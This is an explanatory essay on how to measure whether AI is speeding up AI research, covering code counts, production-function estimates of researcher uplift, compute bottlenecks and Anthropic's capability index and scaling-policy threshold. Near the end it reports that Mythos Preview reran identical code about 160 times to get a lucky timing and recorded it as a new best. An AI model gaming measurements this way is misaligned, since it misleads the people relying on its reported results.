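| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Released versions of software | 1.3x |

An organization that reports only lines of code reports the measure that grows most. The same tools look 13 times as effective by that measure as by number of releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each stage after the code is written, such as reviewing it and deciding what to release.

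They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year, because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Anything else that changed over the year could therefore affect the estimates. They tested the method by applying it to coding tools without AI and by looking for differences in activity before adoption, and found no sign of a serious problem. Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, since one release can contain a single fix or a year's worth of new features.

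Even released software may be of little use to anyone. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new products in their first three months had not increased in any. A growing share of new products had almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether the additional products are poor or people haven't discovered them yet.

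Counting only accepted changes may not filter out useless work, because the person who makes a change is often the one who accepts it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked 2,019 public pull requests made with Claude Code. The person who opened the pull request had merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. Merging in these projects mostly means that the person who made the change was satisfied with it, though it may mean more at a company that requires review.

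Hua's main analysis used 19 days in June 2026 when a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable. Most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. She compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. She estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are consistent with no effect. But the share was already 93% before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement.

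The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is evidence against a large immediate jump in the count. But a week after an upgrade is a short time to learn what a new model can do, and the developers may have made bigger or better changes. A speedup like the one METR's pilot found for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 could leave the count unchanged if people used the time saved to attempt harder work.

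### Queues and targets

A rise in merged code can also come partly from a change in the rules for accepting it. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes there before anyone merges them. While changes wait for review, a count of merged code understates how much people and agents have written. If a company then lets an AI model do more of the reviewing, the backlog clears and the count jumps, even if nobody is writing code any faster.

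A count becomes even less trustworthy once people have a reason to raise it. An engineer whose manager looks at the number of pull requests has a reason to split them into smaller ones. Counts of AI use are even easier to inflate, because an agent can run all night without doing anything useful. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report on a dashboard at Meta that ranked employees by how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they used. The top user's consumption over 30 days could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. A token count can't show whether that use was worth the money.

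These distortions don't all push in the same direction, so a company can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed percentage. It could publish more than one count for the same period, along with its headcount, computing power and rules for review. If lines of code rose eightfold while pull requests doubled and the number of successful experiments stayed the same, readers would at least know where to look for the bottleneck.

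### What else a company could record

Chan and colleagues propose several measures that depend less on how much agents produce. One is **researcher time allocation**. Software would observe what researchers do on their screens and sort it into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and checking their output. A large shift from coding to directing and checking agents would be strong evidence that AI had taken over part of the job. The measure would also show how researchers now spend their time, which can't be learned from an eightfold rise in code.

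Such software would not record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on a walk, or how exhausting an hour of work was. Time use can also change because the company has changed its priorities. Chan and colleagues consider the idea moderately feasible and see employees' privacy as one of the main obstacles.

**Capital share** is easier to calculate, because companies already have the figures in their accounts:

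capital share = computing costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100%

If AI takes over people's work, spending should shift from salaries to computing power, but it can also shift for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $800 million on computing power and $200 million on staff, so its capital share (the share spent on computing power) is 80%. It then replaces half of its staff with agents that cost $100 million to run, and the share rises to 90%. If it had instead kept all its staff and spent another $1 billion on a larger training run, the share would also have risen to 90%.

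To tell these cases apart, Chan and colleagues suggest also recording **how the company divides its computing power** between training, experiments, running agents for its own staff and serving customers. In the example, computing power for internal agents would jump only at the company that replaced staff. Comparing internal use with customer use also helps separate automation from general business growth. Companies will probably consider this information highly sensitive, since it would show competitors how much computing power they have and how they use it.

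Counts of code also leave out what happens after the code is in use. Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling agents' work, including analyses of experiments as well as code, and recording which samples people reviewed, what defects turned up and how long they took to find. This would reveal, for example, if AI doubled the amount of code but the defects later took up half of everyone's time. In a related exercise, Anthropic went back over past failures of its Claude website and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. This is evidence about the value of AI review, but not about whether AI-written code has more defects than human code.

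Defects in research are harder to define than bugs in code, and some mistakes in an analysis may not surface for years. The comparison between people and AI could also be unfair if a company's tests are better at catching the kinds of mistakes people make than the kinds AI makes.

The number of researchers and the spread in their performance are hard to interpret as signs of automation. A company that keeps up its pace with fewer people is probably getting more from AI. But Chan and colleagues expect that people could become more valuable before AI replaces them, because each one can direct more work, so a company may hire more researchers even as it automates. Performance is also hard to compare between people, since a researcher may have little to show for a long time before a major result.

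Companies could also measure how much authority AI has by surveying staff about how it contributed to major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and by listing what agents may do without human approval. An agent that chooses which of two experiments to run may affect research more than one that writes 10,000 lines of code. The list would have to match what people do in practice, because an approval step means little if the person approves every request without checking it.

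Companies would collect most of this information themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that some might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that outside organizations check the results, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures. Even accurate figures could give little warning of a sudden acceleration. If agents did nearly everything but had to wait for people to choose the research direction, most of the measures would already be high, but that one step would still limit progress. Automating it could then speed up research dramatically while changing the measures only slightly.

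## From more code to faster research

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code doesn't mean that its research is eight times as fast. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers' work is only one factor in how fast a company finds better methods. Estimating research pace from the code count therefore takes two conversions, first from code to researcher uplift and then from uplift to research pace. Both rely on simple economic models, and several of their inputs are guesses.

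### When only part of the job speeds up

Amdahl's law gives the most cautious conversion. Let b be the share of her time that a researcher spent coding before AI, and g the factor by which AI speeds up her coding. If she keeps doing the same work in the same proportions, her uplift is

U = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)

With b = 0.5 and g = 8, coding shrinks from half of her old working time to a sixteenth of it. The same work as a whole takes nine sixteenths as long as before, so U is 1.78x, close to the 2x limit for instantaneous coding.

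Amdahl's law assumes that a researcher needs as much code per idea as before. But once code is quick to write, she might test six versions of an idea instead of two, or write a tool that helps her read the results. Anthropic's staff evidently now write more code per project. At the old ratio, they could at most have finished twice as many projects, using twice as much code, but they merged eight times as much code. How far this raises their uplift above the Amdahl figure depends on how useful the extra code is.

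### What eight times as much code implies

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a *production function*. In the most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, a 1% increase in an input always raises output by the same percentage, however much of the input there already is. Write C for the amount of code and N for everything else a researcher produces, such as plans and interpretations of results. Research output Y is then

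Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

If b is 0.5, doubling the code multiplies research output by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Each further doubling multiplies it by the same amount, so each extra line adds less than the one before. When coding gets faster, people who divide their time well will still spend the same share of it on coding, because they write more lines per hour but each line adds less, and the two effects cancel out.

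Kwa applied this function to Anthropic's code. If M is the increase in code output and AI helps with nothing else, researcher uplift is

U = M^b = 8^0.5 = 2.83x

The result depends heavily on b. Kwa used 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The same formula gives 1.87x if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, 2x if they spent a third, and 4.29x if they spent 70%. The estimate also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, 2.83x would become 3.22x.

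The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily code can replace other work. A more general function has a separate number for this, the *elasticity of substitution* σ. When code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people use about σ% more of it relative to that work. If σ is near zero, the two are strong complements, like flour and yeast, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. If σ is well above 1, they are substitutes, and a researcher can make up for less thinking with more code. Because σ stays the same whatever the quantities, economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

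Y = [b × C^ρ + (1 − b) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If researchers divide their time in the most productive way both before and after AI arrives, then

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The formula for U is Amdahl's law when σ is 0 and approaches the Cobb-Douglas result as σ approaches 1. The algebra is easiest at σ = 2 with b = 0.5, where U = (g + 1)/2 and M = g²/U. Setting M to 8 then gives a coding speedup (g) of 4.8x and an uplift (U) of 2.91x.

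The table shows what 8x code output implies at other values of σ. The last column shows the uplift if the coding speedup were the known quantity instead.

| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift if code output is 8x | Uplift if coding speed is 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 2.00x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.18x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
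| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 4.50x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 5.70x |

The uplift inferred from an eightfold rise in code output depends little on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects nearly cancel. If they are complements, researchers shift time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding by much more than 8x, but the extra code is worth less. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, which accounts for part of the 8x, so the speedup is smaller but each extra line is worth more.

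How well the effects cancel depends on M. For values of σ near 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, so M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's 8x happens to be close to this. If its code output rose to 32x, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.6x at σ = 0.5 and 9.0x at σ = 2, so the method will become less useful if the count keeps rising.

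Code output is still more informative than coding speed because it also reflects how people choose to spend their time. A researcher who finds extra code valuable will write more of it, and a measurement of her speed on a fixed coding task would miss that increase.

The count also gives some information about σ. If σ were 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to be coding 114 times as fast as before and spending only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

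Demirer and colleagues found a sharp drop between lines of code and releases on GitHub, which fits a much lower elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that the next stage needs. Kwa's σ is slightly different because it compares coding with all the rest of a researcher's work, and GitHub projects are not AI research. But if σ at Anthropic were also 0.25, Kwa's formulas would imply that coding was about 270 times as fast and took up 1.5% of researchers' time. It would be more natural to conclude that people were writing more code than was useful, a possibility that Kwa's method rules out by assumption.

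### Whether the new code is worth as much

Kwa discusses three plausible ways in which the true uplift could be below 2x.

The first is verbosity: AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, 10 developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa calculates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. The sample was small and the models were old. If the same factor applied at Anthropic, the 8x would fall to 4.4x, and the uplift to 2.09x.

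He doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and he has the impression that newer models are not much wordier. Even if the first 2.5x were all padding, the later increase would be 3.2x, which gives an uplift of 1.79x. However, if coding becomes so fast that researchers stop reading the code, nobody may notice it getting longer.

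**Barely useful code** does something new but of little importance. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI lets people easily produce large amounts of low-value code.

The CES function already allows for some of this, since extra code is worth less and less. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, assuming that the high-stakes speedup is the cube root of the low-stakes one. If, before AI, researchers split their coding time equally between the two, AI would have to make low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast to produce the 8x. The uplift would then be 2.49x. For other plausible splits, it is between 2.33x and 2.66x, or between 1.84x and 2.08x after correcting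 for verbosity.

The extra code must also have some minimum value if people choose sensibly. Suppose AI lets someone build a dashboard in one hour instead of 25, and she does this instead of spending the hour writing important code by hand. Then the dashboard must be worth at least as much to her as one hour of important code, so each of the 25 hours it would have taken without AI is worth at least 4% of an hour spent on important code. Kwa thinks most of his colleagues get less than a 25x speedup on such tasks, so the minimum for them is somewhat higher.

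Researchers may spend more time coding than is productive, because coding with agents can be fun. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI makes coding 8 times as fast. A researcher would get the most done by spending less time coding, for an uplift of 2.18x. But if she enjoys coding, she might still spend half of her week on it. Her code output would rise eightfold, and Kwa's method would credit her with an uplift of 2.75x. Her research output would rise only 1.78-fold, because she would have no more time than before for anything else. Kwa expects this kind of error to grow as AI gets faster, whereas the error from verbose code is closer to a constant factor.

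Some of Kwa's colleagues doubt his central estimate of about 2.5x. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2x plausible but takes these problems more seriously than Kwa does. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. The Cobb-Douglas formula turns that into an uplift of 1.58x, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess for April, which didn't use the code count. Rush also worries more than Kwa about which group of people the figure covers.

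Readers who replied to the post also pointed out that much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, which bring in revenue but don't necessarily speed up research. One reader's team could now test product ideas much faster, but found good ones about as often as before.

### From researcher uplift to research pace

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4x survey result, uses a Cobb-Douglas function again:

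research pace = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means researcher uplift, and compute means computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so if both inputs double, research pace doubles. If only labor doubles, research pace rises by a factor of 1.46. The formula gives the pace at one moment and doesn't account for good ideas getting harder to find. Greenblatt would trust it only for increases of less than about 30x.

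For the overall pace of progress, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds to better methods and a third to larger training runs. AI labor speeds up only the first part, so

overall pace = 2/3 × research pace + 1/3

Kwa's 2.83x gives a research pace of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77x. Two thirds of 1.77 plus one third is about 1.5, so an eightfold increase in code corresponds to an increase of about 50% in the overall pace of progress.

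Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The table shows the results of both conversions for three estimates of useful code: the raw count, the count corrected for verbosity, and Rush's figure.

| Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Labor exponent | Research pace | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 2.83x | 0.3 | 1.37x | 1.24x |
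| 8x | 2.83x | 0.55 | 1.77x | 1.51x |
| 8x | 2.83x | 0.7 | 2.07x | 1.71x |
| 4.4x | 2.09x | 0.3 | 1.25x | 1.17x |
| 4.4x | 2.09x | 0.55 | 1.50x | 1.33x |
| 4.4x | 2.09x | 0.7 | 1.68x | 1.45x |
| 2.5x | 1.58x | 0.3 | 1.15x | 1.10x |
| 2.5x | 1.58x | 0.55 | 1.29x | 1.19x |
| 2.5x | 1.58x | 0.7 | 1.38x | 1.25x |

The labor exponent matters about as much as the correction for verbosity, and even more for predicting when AI will double the overall pace. Doubling it requires a researcher uplift of 5.3x with an exponent of 0.55, 3.7x with 0.7, and 21x with 0.3. Kwa gives a lower figure of about 3.5x because he applies the formula to research pace alone. Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would take around 40x corresponds to a labor exponent of about 0.25, if Anthropic meant researcher uplift and would accept the two-thirds split.

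All of these figures hold computing power constant to isolate what AI labor contributes, but companies keep buying more of it. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research pace by a factor of 1.64 a year even if AI labor adds nothing. Tadepalli uses the same formula to argue about the causes of Anthropic's acceleration.

Greenblatt's two-thirds share for methods looks somewhat high next to published growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Most range from 2.5x to 10x a year, though one for small-scale training is only 1.5x. The computing power used for training has grown by 4x to 5x a year. Because these rates multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and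 improvements of 2.5x to 10x a year account for roughly 35% to 60% of the combined growth. Methods would have to improve by at least 16x a year to account for two thirds. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with different models. It attributes 44% of the time saved by newer models to better methods and 56% to more computing power for training. With a 44% share, a research pace of 1.77x gives an overall pace of 1.34x instead of 1.51x.

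The two sources of progress, better methods and more computing power, may not be independent. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements in methods work best, or only, in very large training runs. If so, the company would get the full benefit of faster research only once it had enough computing power to use the improvements it found.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code. If research effort had quadrupled over those 16 points, as a literal reading of Anthropic's survey might suggest, the gain would be 9% per point. They consider 4x very likely too high, and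 it describes labor alone. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 4x gain in labor would increase the pace of research 2.15x, or about 5% per point, and Kwa's 2.83x would give less than 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current value.

### Many agents and one fast researcher

Greenblatt's formula takes serial uplift as its input, but agents mostly supply parallel labor, which speeds up research less. Trammell (2026) compares research with ordinary production in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company with twice the labor and materials can always make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of the same discovery is mostly worthless. Extra researchers have to find something different to do, and someone has to divide up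 the work and combine the results.

Models usually represent this by raising the amount of parallel labor to a power below 1. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, uses a power of about 0.5 for coding labor, or roughly the square root. Quadrupling the number of coders then helps about as much as doubling the original coders' speed, and having a hundred times as many helps about as much as making the original coders ten times faster.

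For example, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August 2026. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is unrealistic, agents and staff together would supply 4.1 times as much labor as the staff alone. The square root of 4.1 is about 2.0, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a research pace of 1.47x and an overall pace of 1.32x. Without the square-root discount, the research pace would be 2.17x.

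The discount applies only to estimates of parallel labor. Kwa's 2.83x is already a serial figure, so taking its square root would discount it twice. But if a team is surveyed on how many copies of themselves they would need as a replacement, their answers need to be converted to serial figures.

The power of 0.5 is a rough judgment. Agents might coordinate better than people because they can share everything they have read, or worse because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) warns that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

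### Can labor replace computing power?

Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 1. This elasticity is different from the one between code and a researcher's other work. If the elasticity between labor and computing power is above 1, a company with plenty of AI labor can get by with few experiments by designing and choosing them better. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, no matter how much labor the company has.

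According to the Forethought essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with an elasticity of about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The table shows research pace for several elasticities, with labor and computing power weighted equally and computing power held constant.

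| Elasticity between labor and computing power | Research pace if labor rises 2.83x | If labor rises 30x | If labor is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.83 | 1.64x | 4.1x | 32x |
| 1 | 1.68x | 5.5x | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.82x | 11.7x | No limit |

At the uplifts people now estimate, elasticities of 0.83, 1 and 2.58 all give similar research speedups, and only an elasticity near zero would give a very different one. But the choice of elasticity makes an enormous difference to forecasts of what happens when AI does most of the research.

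The main attempt to measure this elasticity is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company minimizes its costs, the amount of research compute per employee depends on relative prices:

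ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The faster companies shift towards computing power as it gets cheaper, the higher σ must be. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labor and computing power are easy to substitute for each other.

Their other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. To learn whether an idea will work in the largest models, researchers may need experiments close to that size, and the largest models kept growing. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept spending a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that labor could not replace the experiments. The estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without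 more experiments.

It isn't obvious which version is right. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments reliably predict what happens at full scale, and the second is closer if they often mislead. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts experiments, this amounts to assuming the number of experiments never changed. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff.

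Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models AI replacing human researchers but leaves the role of computing power for experiments to future research.

The evidence on the exponents in Greenblatt's formula is slightly better. If a company divides its research budget in the best way, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses an exponent of about two thirds for computing power, which leaves one third for labor. Both figures for labor are near the low end of Greenblatt's range. But these shares describe companies with human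 researchers. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Spending on these agents is recorded as computing power, although it buys labor.

### Which numbers rest on data

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in lines of code | 8x | Anthropic's records |
| Verbosity of AI code | 1.22x to 2.57x | Trial data from 10 developers using early-2025 models |
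| Share of time spent coding before AI | 0.5 | Judgment, after asking colleagues and others |
| Elasticity between code and other work | At least 0.5 | Inferred by Kwa; 0.25 for a related quantity in GitHub data |
| Power for parallel labor | About 0.5 | Judgment |
| Labor exponent | 0.55, perhaps 0.3 to 0.7 | Judgment; spending shares suggest about a third |
| Elasticity between labor and computing power | 1 | Assumption; estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 |
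| Share of progress from methods | Two thirds | Judgment; most growth rates suggest 35% to 60% |

Anthropic could measure some of these itself, by using its records to see how much time staff spend coding and by having reviewers compare the length and usefulness of AI and human code. The relationship between labor and computing power is harder to measure because companies usually increase both at once. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of each. That would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labor instead of the number of people.

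An even easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose a manager says that doubling either one alone would give 1.33x the progress and doubling both would give 2x. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, the two separate gains would multiply to give the joint gain, but 1.33 × 1.33 is only 1.78. Because the joint gain is larger than that, labor and computing power are complements, and these answers imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

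## Model improvement rates and Anthropic's twofold threshold

Estimating a company's pace of progress from the amount of code it produces requires several guesses. The company can avoid them by measuring how quickly its models improve. If the models improve more each month than they used to, the company's overall pace of progress has risen, whatever the reason.

To measure improvement, the company needs a score for each model. A single benchmark can distinguish only a few generations of models, because older ones get almost everything wrong and newer ones get almost everything right. A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one scale.

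### From benchmark scores to an index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Anthropic adapted it for internal use, adding its own benchmarks, and introduced its version (AECI) in the Mythos Preview system card of April 2026. Both use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing people who answered different exam questions. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale and a steepness α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Then

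expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model that scores 73% on it has a capability of about 155. Another model scores 27% on a different benchmark with the same steepness and a difficulty of 160. Its capability is also about 155, so the index can compare the two models although they took different tests.

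A benchmark gives little information about a model if it is too easy for that model. In the example, scoring 51% instead of 50% raises a model's estimated capability by 0.2 points, while scoring 99% instead of 98% raises it by 3.5. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less certain.

The April version of AECI drew on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. To get error bars, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time. The error bars show how much a score depends on particular benchmarks in Anthropic's list, but not whether the list as a whole favors some abilities over others. Anthropic named the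 choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every C and D and halving every α would leave all the expected scores the same. That wouldn't affect a comparison between two rates of improvement, because both would double. But stretching one end of the scale more than the other would change the comparison. For example, a second scale could rank the models in the same order but have capability double whenever AECI rises by 10 points. A company that gains a steady 10 points a year on AECI would seem to improve twice as fast each year as the year before on the second scale. The main argument for using AECI is that Anthropic's models had risen along a fairly straight line on it, which makes a bend easy to notice. A point near the top of AECI may still take more or less research than one near the bottom.

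### Dividing one slope by another

Anthropic plots AECI over time, keeping only the models that set a new company record, each at its highest-scoring setting. It then picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it. If the slopes of the two lines are s₁ and s₂ points a year, then

slope ratio = s₂ / s₁

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and 2 means models gain points twice as fast as before. The start of a change in pace isn't obvious, so Anthropic repeats the calculation with a breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest one.

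Small changes in the data can change the slope ratio a lot. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 16 points a year, and its newest model came out two months after the last one and scored 8 points higher. That is a rate of 48 points a year, so the ratio is 3. The true ratio is 1.5 if the newest score is 4 points too high and 4.5 if it is 4 points too low. If the company had released the same model a month later, the ratio would have been 2.

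Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration, since a speedup would still leave the company to find out its cause. It reasons that AI can't be speeding up progress if progress hasn't sped up. This inference can fail if good ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. The slope ratio is then 1, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

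### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 includes a threshold for automated research and development, which the company can reach in two ways. The newsletter writer Zinner (2026) summarizes both in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

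The other way is for Anthropic to observe or expect as much progress across models in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline pace. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

The policy compares the current pace of progress with two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. The two comparisons can produce different ratios. Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year before 2025, 15 in 2025 because of its researchers' own ideas, and 20 in 2026 with heavy use of AI. Progress in 2026 was 1.33 times the fastest rate without AI. But if the company would have gained only 10 points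 that year without AI, because the ideas behind the 2025 gains had been exhausted, progress was twice the expected rate.

Anthropic has said it wants to detect a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, before the acceleration becomes extreme. Hiring or a new data center could also trigger a threshold based only on the total pace. Requiring the acceleration to be linked to AI avoids this, but the decision then depends partly on judgments about causes, which the index can't provide.

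### Mythos Preview and the first bend

Before April 2026, Anthropic relied on research tasks to rule out dangerous acceleration, because a model that failed them probably couldn't contribute much to research. By April, models were passing nearly all of them. For example, Mythos Preview made one piece of code run 399 times as fast, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to about 40 hours of human work. The tasks could no longer rule out dangerous acceleration, and Anthropic began to report the slope ratio.

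With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models gained 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. Mythos Preview was the only model after Opus 4.6, so the higher ratio depends heavily on a single uncertain score. It also depends on the date assigned to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the company announced the model.

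Anthropic reported that removing groups of benchmarks or models left the ratio relatively stable, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. So there is good evidence that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but the evidence doesn't establish a precise factor.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress, and gave four reasons. The most direct was that it could trace the gains it had identified to human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers some further information.

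It also argued that the measurement looks backward. Any acceleration in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so it wouldn't show that Mythos Preview itself had crossed the threshold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that this should make people more worried, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one would probably cause a larger one. His point depends on AI having caused the gains, which Anthropic denied, but it means the time lag isn't a separate reason for reassurance.

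The remaining reasons were that the 4x productivity gain staff reported was too small to double overall progress, and that when Anthropic investigated early reports of major research contributions by the model, it found that the contributions were smaller than first reported.

Anthropic's decision rested mainly on daily experience with Mythos Preview. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed their work, judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of several failures Anthropic described, a user asked the model to make a program run faster. After optimizing the program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one lucky result as a new best.

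Failures like this are strong evidence that the model couldn't replace a researcher, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress. People can throw out a bad measurement and still get a lot of useful work from the same model. Anthropic considered this unlikely to double the pace of progress. It already had a lot of talent and computing power working on its models, so it expected that only very broad abilities, or extreme specialized ones, could speed up progress that much. It thought the specialized ones would be obvious to its staff.

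Outside testers also found a clear improvement. On an unpublished machine learning task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four. The task gave quick, clear feedback, which makes it easier to automate than most research. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

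### One large step or a faster trend

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 points above the line fitted to Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which was within the error bars, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. In the April fit, the slope up to Opus 4.6 was 15.7 points a year, so the baseline also depends on the data and on how Anthropic fits the line.

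Opus 4.7 is a weak test of whether Mythos Preview speeds up research, because Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out. But Opus 4.7 does suggest that whatever lifted Mythos Preview above the trend did not lift all of Anthropic's models equally.

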